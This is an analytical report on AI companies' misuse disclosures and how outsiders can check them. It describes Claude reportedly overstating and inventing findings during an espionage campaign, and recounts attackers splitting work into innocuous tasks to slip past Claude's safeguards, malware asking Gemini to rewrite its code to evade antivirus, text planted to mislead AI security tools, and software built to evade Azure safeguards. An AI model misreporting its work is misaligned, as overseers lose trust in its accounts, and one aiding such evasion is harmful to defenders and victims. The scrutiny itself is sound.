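# How Google, Microsoft and Meta report AI misuse, and how far outsiders can check their claims

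## What would make a report of AI misuse checkable, and do OpenAI and Anthropic meet that standard?

A misuse report is a company's public account of how people used AI for malicious ends, or abused its platform with the help of AI, and how the company responded. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) all publish such reports. The practice is fairly new. OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint report in February 2024, and OpenAI has since published several a year on its own.

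A company's threat intelligence team usually writes its misuse reports. The team tracks threat actors (people or groups that carry out malicious activity online) using provider logs, the company's private records of accounts, prompts and model outputs. Outsiders do not have those records, so a hospital deciding which internet addresses to block, or a legislator drafting an AI bill, depends heavily on what the company chooses to disclose.

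### Five claims and the evidence for them

Misuse reports tend to run together five claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor used the model | Account records, prompts and outputs | The AI company |
| A piece of malware or content exists | A sample, a file hash, a web domain, a post | Anyone who obtains it |
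| A named group or state is behind it | Overlaps with known servers, tools, targets and habits | The AI company, security firms, governments |
| AI made a difference to the operation | Prompts and failures set beside results, and a comparison with similar work done without AI | The AI company for the prompts, victims and platforms for the results |
| The company's action stopped it | Signs of activity after the ban | Victims, other platforms, other AI companies |

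Use of the model is the hardest of these to check, because text and code carry no reliable mark of their origin. A phishing email written by ChatGPT looks much like one written by a rival model or a fluent human, and only the log links the text to an account. The main exception is malware that contacts a model while it runs, because its code contains the call to the model. Google described one example, PROMPTFLUX, in 2025.

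It is far easier to check that a reported file exists. A file hash is a short string computed from a file that in practice identifies it, so two analysts whose files have the same hash know they have the same file. They can look up the hash on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service where people upload suspicious files and researchers retrieve and compare them.

In an invented example, an AI company reports that a group it calls Tin Lantern used the company's chatbot to write a program that steals saved passwords. The company adds that Tin Lantern works for a foreign intelligence service, that AI cut the work from weeks to days, and that banning six accounts ended the campaign. It publishes one file hash and one web domain.

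A university analyst searches VirusTotal for the hash and finds that somebody uploaded the file in March. She runs it on an isolated machine and watches it copy the browser's passwords, which confirms that the malware exists and works as the company described. But she can't determine from the file who prompted the chatbot, or whether anyone did, so she has to rely on the company's account of the chatbot's role.

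The domain gives her some evidence for attribution, the judgement that a given threat actor or state is behind an activity, because it points to a server that a security firm linked to the same intelligence service last year. But criminals rent servers too, and the firm may have been wrong. To test whether Tin Lantern saved weeks, she would need its earlier programs, with dates, and its prompts, including the ones that failed. She might find it easier to check whether the ban ended the campaign, since a new version of the program appearing on VirusTotal three weeks later would show that it continued.

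### Who gets to see the artifacts

The hash, the domain and the sample are all artifacts, meaning evidence that an outsider can examine. Some are also indicators of compromise (IOCs), technical traces that let others look for the same activity in their own systems. Anyone can read a hash or a domain that a company prints in its report. Other artifacts are available only to registered users. On VirusTotal, for example, anyone can search for a hash, but downloading the sample generally requires a paid account. Companies also share artifacts privately with peers and governments under information-sharing agreements. This may protect many people, but it gives the public nothing to check, and a recipient's silence does not confirm the company's claims.

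Companies have decent reasons to withhold some evidence. Logs contain personal data about victims as well as attackers. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, OpenAI blacked out parts of a scam centre's status report on its victims. Publishing the address of a live server warns its owner to move it, and explaining which habit gave an account away teaches other attackers to avoid that habit. These reasons are strong for prompts and account details, but weaker for the hash of a file that has already spread or a fake news site that anyone can visit.

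Readers also have reasons for suspicion. The first is that the company picks the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so a reader cannot infer from them how common misuse is. Larger counts have the same problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, but these included only accounts that its own safeguards and investigators had caught.

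Commercial interest is the other reason. Google and Microsoft sell security services, and an alarming report is good advertising for them. Sometimes the subject of a report affects the company's business more directly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes two clusters of accounts, one of which had produced posts blaming data centers for higher electricity prices, and OpenAI needs data centers. Anthropic's September 2026 report counts the copying of its models as misuse, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that the report names two competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The findings may be correct, but these interests give readers more reason than usual to ask for the artifacts.

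### OpenAI: links, screenshots and stated limits

OpenAI's 2026 reports deal largely with scams and influence operations, which typically leave behind web pages or posts, so its evidence consists of names, screenshots and links. In February OpenAI named a fake dating service, "Klub Romantis", whose operators in Cambodia seemed to be handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI said it could not verify these figures, which came from what the scammers had typed. For a second scam, which used fake law firms, it could point to public alerts from the FBI and at least one impersonated firm. The alerts are independent evidence of the scam, but the evidence linking it to ChatGPT still comes from OpenAI's logs.

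The same report illustrates why closing an account, which ends only one person's access to one model, may not end an operation. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back.

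OpenAI is also fairly cautious about how much difference AI makes. Some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and the company concluded that how popular the posting accounts were probably mattered more than the use of AI. Renée DiResta (2026) is similarly cautious about the field as a whole in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writing that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns but that it remains uncertain whether the campaigns change public opinion.

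OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, showed how far outsiders can get with this kind of evidence. It described banning accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with a street address in Israel. The report gave the site's name, the names of some Telegram channels, and links to copied articles beside their originals. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

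Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, contacted people whom the site listed as experts. One of them, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, said she had no association with the institute. After OpenAI's post appeared, the site also replaced an Australian food scientist's byline on one article with the name of one of the real authors. An archive search showed that the site had existed since February 2025 but had published nothing before October of that year, while OpenAI's sample starts in September. The mismatch may mean little, since web archives save pages only occasionally and a site can backdate its articles, but outsiders can catch such details only when a company names the site.

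Outsiders can therefore confirm that the content was misleading, but Russian involvement is harder to test. OpenAI's evidence that the promoters worked from Russia is mainly account data, and it acknowledged that it could not determine how the operators in Russia, the institute and a handful of real people in Israel were related. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not legitimate, and argued that third parties citing its work does not prove they cooperated with it.

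OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, includes a different kind of outside evidence. It covers a Russian operation behind a supposed Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center, and an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI cited fact-checks and official denials that seemed to respond to the Russian group's fabrications. In May, for instance, Bolivia's government publicly denied a claim, made in a fake recording of a water company employee, that it was about to cut off water to La Paz.

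Anyone can read the denial and conclude that the recording circulated widely enough to worry officials. OpenAI used such reactions in rating the operation 5 on a six-step scale of how far content spreads, the highest rating it had yet given. But the denial doesn't show who made the recording. OpenAI again relied on provider logs for its claim that the Russian group controlled the think tank. The logs contained internal reports, generated with ChatGPT, in which the operators discussed wages, hiring and firing. OpenAI did not name any Russian agency, which seems right given that evidence.

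### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's most contested report gave outsiders much less to check. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, described an operation the company had detected in mid-September and labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had built a framework around Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and used it to target roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

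After a human operator entered a target, the framework split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Copies of Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data they took. People approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to exploitation. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. It also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made some up, including credentials that did not work.

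Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators who publish on an intrusion usually include evidence that other defenders can search for. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports a complaint from Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that the techniques were off-the-shelf ones with existing detections. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant writing as "Kostas T", who scored the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff" in a BleepingComputer article that the AI Incident Database reprints. BleepingComputer also asked for technical information but received no answer.

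Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied through CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. This partly answers Beaumont's complaint, because the firms that received the indicators could defend themselves, and Anthropic says it notified affected organisations where appropriate. Beaumont's point about common tools also weakens the complaint, since hashes of freely available software would have been little help to anyone. The addresses of the attackers' servers would have been more useful, because any company could have searched its old traffic for them. Private sharing also does not help outsiders establish whether the campaign happened as described.

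A separate objection to the 80 to 90 percent figure is that Anthropic inferred it from the tempo and volume of requests and from patterns of activity, without defining the unit of work it counted. The figure also seems to leave out the work people did to build the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done. Anthropic holds the prompts, code samples and record of failures that would settle much of this.

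Anthropic claimed high confidence in its attribution. SC Media observed that the report did not explain the method and that no government agency had yet publicly corroborated the finding. Klein then told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that the targets would suit China's Ministry of State Security. He also said that the hackers worked from nine to six, took weekends off and paused on a Chinese holiday, and that there was more he could not disclose. The overlaps could be strong evidence if outsiders could see them. The office hours are weak evidence, since an impostor could keep them too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American model, and speculated that the hackers wanted the attention.

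MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, now lists the campaign under a "likely China nexus" actor. Its description closely follows Anthropic's account, so the entry adds little independent support. Anthropic also used less certain wording in its September 2026 report, where it referred to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign without explaining the change.

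### Anthropic's report of September 2026

The newer report, which covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives outsiders considerably more to check. For several hacking cases it lists indicators, including attackers' internet addresses, domains and Telegram groups. For influence operations it adds archived pages and account names. In one case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The report includes a representative sample of the sites, and Anthropic made the full list available separately. Readers can visit the sites, look up the domains' registration dates, and compare the near-identical articles that Anthropic says appeared within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025.

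Attribution is also better supported in some cases. Anthropic linked a Russian espionage operation to the group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, and noted that Microsoft had two months earlier described the same method of attack through hotel WiFi. In a case from the Central African Republic, the research project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the first tip and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic tended to say when its evidence was thin. For example, it had only low confidence that one operator who targeted Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

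The claims about Claude itself are as hard to check as they were in 2025. For example, Anthropic shows a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa and states that it matches Claude's output word for word, but does not show the output. Anthropic also asserts in many cases that AI provided "uplift", which it defines as a gain in speed, scale or depth, mostly without a comparison that an outsider could rerun. It is more cautious about influence operations, most of which drew little or no genuine engagement.

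The bans are also weak evidence that an operation stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer track an influence operation once the content is published. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects those behind the operation to try again. Anthropic found a Kenyan campaign through a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. Such exchanges are a real check on whether a ban worked, but they take place between companies.

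An outsider with access to the logs could test much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both began admitting independent assessors in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether those assessors are allowed to examine the evidence behind misuse reports.

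## What can outsiders check in Microsoft's reports?

Microsoft encounters AI misuse in several roles. Its threat intelligence team tracks hacking groups, its incident responders investigate break-ins at customers, and its Azure cloud service sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft has reported its findings in blog posts, an annual report and a lawsuit. These differ widely in how much evidence they give outsiders.

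### The joint report of February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published companion posts about five state-linked groups that had used large language models. Microsoft gave a short profile of each group.

| Group | State, according to Microsoft | Reported use of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence, GRU Unit 26165) | Research on satellites and radar, basic scripting |
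| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Research on think tanks, experts and known software flaws; scripting; text probably meant for phishing emails |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (probable link to the Revolutionary Guard) | Phishing emails, code, ways to avoid detection on a hacked machine |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on technologies and flaws, scripting, translation, help with commands for use after a break-in |
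| Salmon Typhoon | China | Questions about intelligence agencies, public figures and politics; fixing code; translating technical papers |

Some of Microsoft's descriptions are fairly specific. Crimson Sandstorm generated one phishing email that pretended to be from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. The model declined Salmon Typhoon's request for help with potentially malicious code.

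But the post contains no prompts or outputs, account names, file hashes, domains or internet addresses, so a feminist organisation that suspected it had received the Iranian email would have nothing to search its inbox for. The only date given for any group's use of a model is "throughout 2023", for Salmon Typhoon. Each profile ends with the statement that all the group's accounts and assets "have been disabled", but doesn't include how many there were, when they were disabled or which company disabled them.

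Microsoft also proposed nine categories of malicious language model use for MITRE's catalogues. Four of the nine, including using models to get around security features, don't appear in any group's profile. Microsoft said the list also covered "other potential misuse", so it is not a record of what the five groups did.

Microsoft and OpenAI reported that they had seen no particularly novel techniques and no significant attacks using the models they monitored, and that the groups seemed to treat AI as another productivity tool. This modest conclusion ran against Microsoft's interest as a security vendor, which makes it more believable, but it also suited both companies because they were selling access to the models.

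### Did OpenAI confirm Microsoft's findings?

The matching reports from Microsoft and OpenAI seem to be weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Microsoft says its analysts collected activity from infrastructure they already associated with the groups, then shared it with OpenAI, which looked for malicious use of its platform.

Suppose Microsoft passes on an internet address that it associates with Forest Blizzard, and OpenAI finds an account that used the address to ask about radar. OpenAI has then confirmed that somebody at that address used ChatGPT, but it still relies on Microsoft for the claim that the address belongs to Russian military intelligence, and would repeat any mistake Microsoft made. Microsoft also listed the names that other researchers use for the groups, such as APT28 for Forest Blizzard and Kimsuky for Emerald Sleet. These names are good evidence that the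 groups exist, but those researchers had not examined the accounts.

The companies were also business partners. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing discussed below, says that Microsoft began a multiyear investment in OpenAI in 2019 and that OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's infrastructure. Both companies benefited from showing that they policed those models. OpenAI's logs could still have contradicted Microsoft's leads, so the exchange was a real check on whether the accounts existed and what their users asked, though a poor one on attribution.

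### SesameOp: a detailed analysis without a hash

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), published in November, gave defenders much more information they could use. It analyses a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. The company's incident responders had found the backdoor that July in a network that intruders had been inside for several months.

The attackers controlled SesameOp through the OpenAI Assistants API, an interface that developers use to build customised AI assistants. They left an encrypted command in an OpenAI account. The infected computer checked the account, decrypted the command, ran it and posted the encrypted result back. Because the traffic went to a legitimate service, it was less likely to look suspicious. The attackers abused an AI company's service, but they used it only to relay commands and results, without using a language model.

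Microsoft published the names of the malware's two components, the marker files it leaves on a machine, the name of the internal lock that stops two copies running at once, and a description of the encryption and message format. It also supplied a search query that lists which programs on a company's computers connect to OpenAI. The query will return plenty of legitimate software, but an unlikely program in the list would be worth checking.

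The post names neither the victim nor a threat actor, and it gives no file hash. An analyst who finds a file with the right name would therefore have to compare its code with Microsoft's description, which is detailed enough for that. An advisory from the security company Integrity360 lists much the same names and strings, so it repeats Microsoft's indicators and provides no independent evidence for them.

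OpenAI's contribution is stronger evidence in this case than in 2024. The malware contained an API key, which works like a password for software, so the code pointed to an OpenAI account. OpenAI disabled the key and the account, and the review found that the account had made only limited calls to OpenAI's services. Outsiders know this from Microsoft's post, but the claim concerns one identifiable account.

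### North Korean IT workers and the March 2026 research

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) deals mainly with North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. Microsoft tracks them as Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet. It reports that Jasper Sleet used a face-swapping application to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide accents in interviews. One picture shows two résumés, supposedly from different people, with the same face on different backgrounds. The picture is persuasive evidence of fraud, although Microsoft did not publish the original files.

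The post also includes prompts, but these are illustrations, not the logs missing from the 2024 report. Microsoft introduces them as the kind of thing that threat actors "might" type, and one asks for a list of Greek names. The post also repeats a finding from February 2024, that Emerald Sleet researched a Windows flaw, without giving the date, so a reader could easily count it as a second observation. Microsoft states that it disrupted "thousands of accounts" connected with the fake workers, but it does not specify over what period, or whether these were AI accounts, email accounts or something else.

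To support its claim that Coral Sleet wrote malware with AI, Microsoft shows code from a program called OtterCookie. The code contains emoji check marks and chatty comments, which Microsoft calls "consistent with" AI assistance. This is suggestive, but some human programmers write like that too, and an attacker can delete the emojis. The malware family is known outside Microsoft. Malpedia, a malware catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, files the post under OtterCookie in its entry *AI as tradecraft* (2026). But Microsoft gives no hash, so a researcher can't tell which sample the screenshots show. Microsoft also advises some customers to match their data against the malicious domains "mentioned in this blog post", but the post lists none.

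In March, Microsoft said it had not yet seen threat actors make large-scale use of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little human prompting. By October it was reporting such use in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). According to that post, a group called Storm-0940 used an agent tool, ARTEX, to speed up a compromise involving ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers using ARTEX to search the code-hosting site GitHub for credentials. Naming the tool and a company helps outsiders check these claims, because other researchers can look for ARTEX and ConnectWise has its own records.

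### Three claims in the 2026 Digital Defense Report

Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* is much broader. The edition that Microsoft (2026) released on 1 October mostly covers July 2025 to June 2026 and cites more than 165 trillion security signals a day. Outsiders can't rerun an analysis of those signals, so they need to know how Microsoft arrived at each claim.

Microsoft's most prominent claim is about speed. The opening statement says AI has "compressed the security cycle from days to minutes". The online summary, Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), has the same date but says AI is compressing parts of the attack chain "from days to seconds". Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports the narrower claim that attackers already inside a network now need minutes to find credentials, move between machines and take data out.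 These claims may describe different things, but a measured result should not change so easily from minutes to seconds. To test any of them, a reader would need start and end times for a known set of intrusions, and some reason to attribute the difference to AI.

In a November digest for security managers on its community site, Microsoft (2026) reports that a ransomware group called Storm-1175 went from exploiting a flaw to deploying its ransomware in as little as 24 hours. That is fast, but it is hours rather than minutes, and Microsoft doesn't mention AI in the example. The digest also reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added more than 110 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. Anyone can check this because the list is public, but the list doesn't show whether the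 attackers used AI.

Coker reports that phishing rose from 7% of the incidents in Microsoft's data to 23% in a year, and that generative AI is likely part of the reason. Over the same period, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) fell from 15% to 7%. Phishing is normally a kind of social engineering, so these figures make sense only if Microsoft counted it separately. If Microsoft reclassified some social engineering incidents as phishing, that could explain up to half of the 16-point rise in phishing. Even if the whole rise is real, the figures don't show that AI caused it.

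The claim that attacks are becoming autonomous is easier to trace. According to the digest, the report's timeline starts with the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, so the doubts about that case also apply to the timeline. It then moves to laboratory tests in which models completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reached a similar result. These results are good evidence of what the models can do, though Microsoft's example had no defenders.

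The real-world case is JADEPUFFER, a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig documented in July 2026, just after the report's main period. In *Storm-3168*, a case report for Microsoft, Weizman and Mudi (2026) linked it to attacks on Azure customers. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports that one of these intrusions lasted 18 hours, during which the attackers deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted.

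Sysdig and Microsoft are separate companies with separate customers, so this is better corroboration than the joint report of 2024, but it is still incomplete. The digest says only that the intrusions Microsoft saw "share elements" with JADEPUFFER, which might mean the same attackers or just similar tools. A victim can confirm that its storage disappeared, but will find it harder to tell whether an AI agent, an ordinary script or a person gave the commands. The digest also says that AI-orchestrated attacks remain few and that people still direct most complex intrusions.

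### The Storm-2139 lawsuit

Microsoft has disclosed the most detail in cases it took to court. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they used stolen customer keys to enter the Azure OpenAI Service and custom software to evade its safeguards. According to the complaint, they generated "thousands of harmful images", including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139.

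Microsoft filed the suit under seal, and the court unsealed it in January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. By then a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme, according to Law360's docket page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that the company had identified two people in Illinois and Florida and was preparing criminal referrals.

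The amended complaint lists aliases, websites and public code repositories, and describes what each defendant allegedly did. It also alleges that some of them abused other companies' AI services, including Google's, a claim those companies could check against their own logs. The complaint is more precise than the blog post, which describes the network's users as people who made prohibited images. According to the complaint, three of the unnamed defendants gained access but did not appear to have made any.

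There are good reasons for this care. A lawyer who signs a federal complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after further investigation, and a judge can impose penalties if that is untrue. To get its preliminary injunction, Microsoft had to persuade the judge that it would probably win the case. A lawsuit can also force other companies to hand over records through "discovery", which Microsoft credits with helping to identify the defendants. Most importantly, defendants can dispute Microsoft's claims in court, whereas members of Forest Blizzard won't come forward to dispute a blog post.

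But defendants who live abroad may never appear. If they don't, the court can enter a default judgment, generally accepting the plaintiff's account of the facts without testing it. No public report of a trial, judgment or settlement in this case appears to exist, so Microsoft's claims about the four people remain allegations.

The public also can't count or assess the images. Microsoft kept them and the prompts out of its filings to avoid spreading them further, which seems right. CyberScoop noted that the company did not specify how the images broke its rules.

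The case also does not establish that the scheme ended. The complaint describes several versions of the same access software, held by different people, and seizing one website would not have removed them. Microsoft cites panicked messages among the network's members, and emails in which suspected members blamed one another, as signs that the seizure worked. These do suggest that it hurt the network.

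## What can outsiders check in Google's reports on Gemini and AI-enabled malware?

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) draws on evidence about hackers from Google's Gemini models and from two Google-owned businesses, VirusTotal and Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at other companies. GTIG's January 2025 misuse report covered what hackers typed into Gemini. Its later reports focus more on malware that contacts a model while running, and claims about this malware are easier for outsiders to check.

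### The January 2025 counts

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covers government-backed hackers and propagandists who used the Gemini web application. Google started with groups it already tracked, matched their technical traces to activity on its platforms, and then had human analysts and a language model examine their prompts. It found hacking groups from more than 20 countries, including over 20 groups linked to China, over 10 to Iran, nine to North Korea and three to Russia. The Iranian groups used Gemini most. Typical requests were for help with coding, translation, and research on targets and published software flaws. Google concluded that these users were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities".

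All of these counts rest on Google's logs and its private judgement of which account belonged to which group, so they omit any group Google failed to recognise. Google could not explain why the Russian groups used Gemini so little, but suggested they might prefer Russian tools or models running on their own machines. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how much each country's hackers use AI.

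Even the total number of hacking groups is unclear. SC Media's *Generative AI exploited by dozens of state-backed hackers* gives "more than 57", a figure it took from The Hacker News, but Google's figures for the four countries add up to a little over 42. The rest could be hacking groups from other countries, or propaganda groups, which Google counted separately. The next three reports did not update the counts, so readers can't use them to tell whether misuse grew.

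### Five malware families

In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a new phase. According to its summary, attackers were now "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", as well as using AI for productivity. The report listed five malware families.

| Malware | What it does | Role of AI | Status, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
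| PROMPTFLUX | Hides behind a decoy installer and tries to spread | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Steals and encrypts files | Has a language model write scripts during the attack | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information | Asks a Qwen model for the commands to run | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals developers' credentials | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets | Observed in operations |

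The summary fits three of the five, but only two of those, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, had a model do part of the attacker's work in a real operation. The more alarming idea, that malware now rewrites itself to escape detection, depends on PROMPTFLUX, which Google classed as experimental. But the report's first key finding describes both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL as disguising their own code, so a reader could easily conclude that hackers were already using self-rewriting malware in attacks.

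### What PROMPTFLUX could do

GTIG identified PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. The program was designed to send Gemini periodic requests for code that antivirus software would not recognise, and then replace itself with the new version. Each version would have a different file hash, so a scanner that checks for known files would miss it. One variant included an instruction to rewrite the whole program every hour.

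Google is much more cautious in the body of its report than in the summary. PROMPTFLUX's developer had switched off the function that would have installed the new code, although the malware did save Gemini's answers to a log. The code also limited how often it could contact Gemini. Google said that PROMPTFLUX could not, in its current state, compromise a victim's network or device, and did not attribute it to any known group. As with SesameOp, the code contained an API key, and Google disabled the assets connected with the activity.

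Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that GTIG found PROMPTFLUX while scanning uploads to VirusTotal. According to a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the malware's author seemed to be using VirusTotal to test whether scanners would catch it. If so, the upload is evidence that someone was developing the malware, but not that it had reached a victim.

VirusTotal (2025) also describes an interface that lets outside researchers run automated queries across samples, web addresses and campaigns. The November report does not list file hashes, but it gives the names of PROMPTFLUX's main module and log file, which a researcher could search for. Google had more useful information for defenders about an Iranian group, whose hackers had pasted a script into Gemini that contained the domain of their control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt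 the campaign, but the report does not print the domain.

Google did not describe the threat consistently. In a blog post on the same day, Google (2025) wrote that attackers were "experimenting" with AI-enabled operations. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of GTIG, wrote that they were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. A later summary, Google's *AI risk and resilience*, no longer mentioned experimenting and stated that GTIG had "confirmed" a move to active deployment. Aviatrix, a security vendor, described PROMPTFLUX entering company networks through email attachments and spreading inside them, which contradicts Google's finding that the malware could not compromise a network.

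### What outside analysts made of the samples

Other security firms' findings support the cautious version. Splunk's *Analytics Story* calls PROMPTFLUX a proof-of-concept sample and lists traces that defenders can look for, such as unusual programs contacting Gemini. *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025), a feature for Assured Intelligence, quotes Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4, who used VirusTotal results to argue that the malware posed little threat. More than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. Kraemer called PROMPTLOCK "easily detected", but that seems too strong if up to two thirds of the scanners missed it.

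David Sancho of Trend Micro told O’Flaherty that the malware was not much harder to detect than other malware, because a call to Gemini would stand out on a network where nobody used it. He added that malware relying on an outside service breaks when the provider disables its key, as Google had done. Sancho also said all the samples called Gemini, but PROMPTSTEAL did not, so his remarks apply best to PROMPTFLUX.

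The strongest objection came from the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, as O'Flaherty reports through another consultant, Tony Gee. Hutchins argued that PROMPTFLUX has no method of its own for evading antivirus software and relies on Gemini for one, which Gemini can't supply. This criticism was reasonable in 2025 but may not remain so. The code requested the newest version of a Gemini model, so a better model could have improved the malware without any work by its author.

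Hutchins's second argument in Expel's *AI malware* depends less on how good Gemini is. Criminals could already buy effective tools that rewrite malware without AI, so they have little reason to switch to a worse method. To answer him, Google would need to show that the AI version evades detection better or costs less. The November report includes no such comparison.

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that "most of this is experimental" but called it a step forward from the hypothetical. He was not replying to Hutchins directly, but he conceded much of the critics' case. His description also matches the body of the report better than its summary.

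### Malware that others reported

PROMPTSTEAL has the strongest outside evidence of the five families. Google reported that APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, used it against Ukraine, and noted that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, had reported the same malware under the name LAMEHUG. CERT-UA works for the country under attack and does not depend on Google's logs. The malware contacted its model through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, so anyone with a sample can confirm from the code that it uses AI.

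It is less clear how much the AI helped. The model generated commands to gather system information and copy documents, but a programmer could have put those commands straight into the malware. Google's report also does not explain how GTIG linked the malware to APT28.

Researchers at New York University's engineering school built the PROMPTLOCK malware as a proof of concept, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Google labelled it a proof of concept but still listed it in a section about threat actors developing new AI capabilities, without mentioning the university. NYU then cited Google's report as confirmation that attackers were making similar malware. Readers who see both pages may count two pieces of evidence of criminal use, but PROMPTLOCK is evidence only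 that such malware is possible.

ESET was also the first to identify PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones. Google published its own analysis in the May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which says that PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns instructions on where to tap or swipe. Early public accounts described the malware using this to keep itself running. GTIG concluded that its designers meant it to handle many other tasks, because the goal is supplied separately from the main instructions.

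Two companies have therefore examined the malware, and anyone else with a sample could check GTIG's analysis of the code. Google reported finding no apps containing PROMPTSPY on its Play store, but did not say how many victims there were. Its account is good evidence of what the program can do, but gives little indication of how much harm it has done.

### Indicators in February 2026

Google made checking easier with the February edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) by putting indicators of compromise in a free collection for registered users. This is less open than printing them in the report, but much better than the private sharing that drew complaints about Anthropic's GTG-1002 report.

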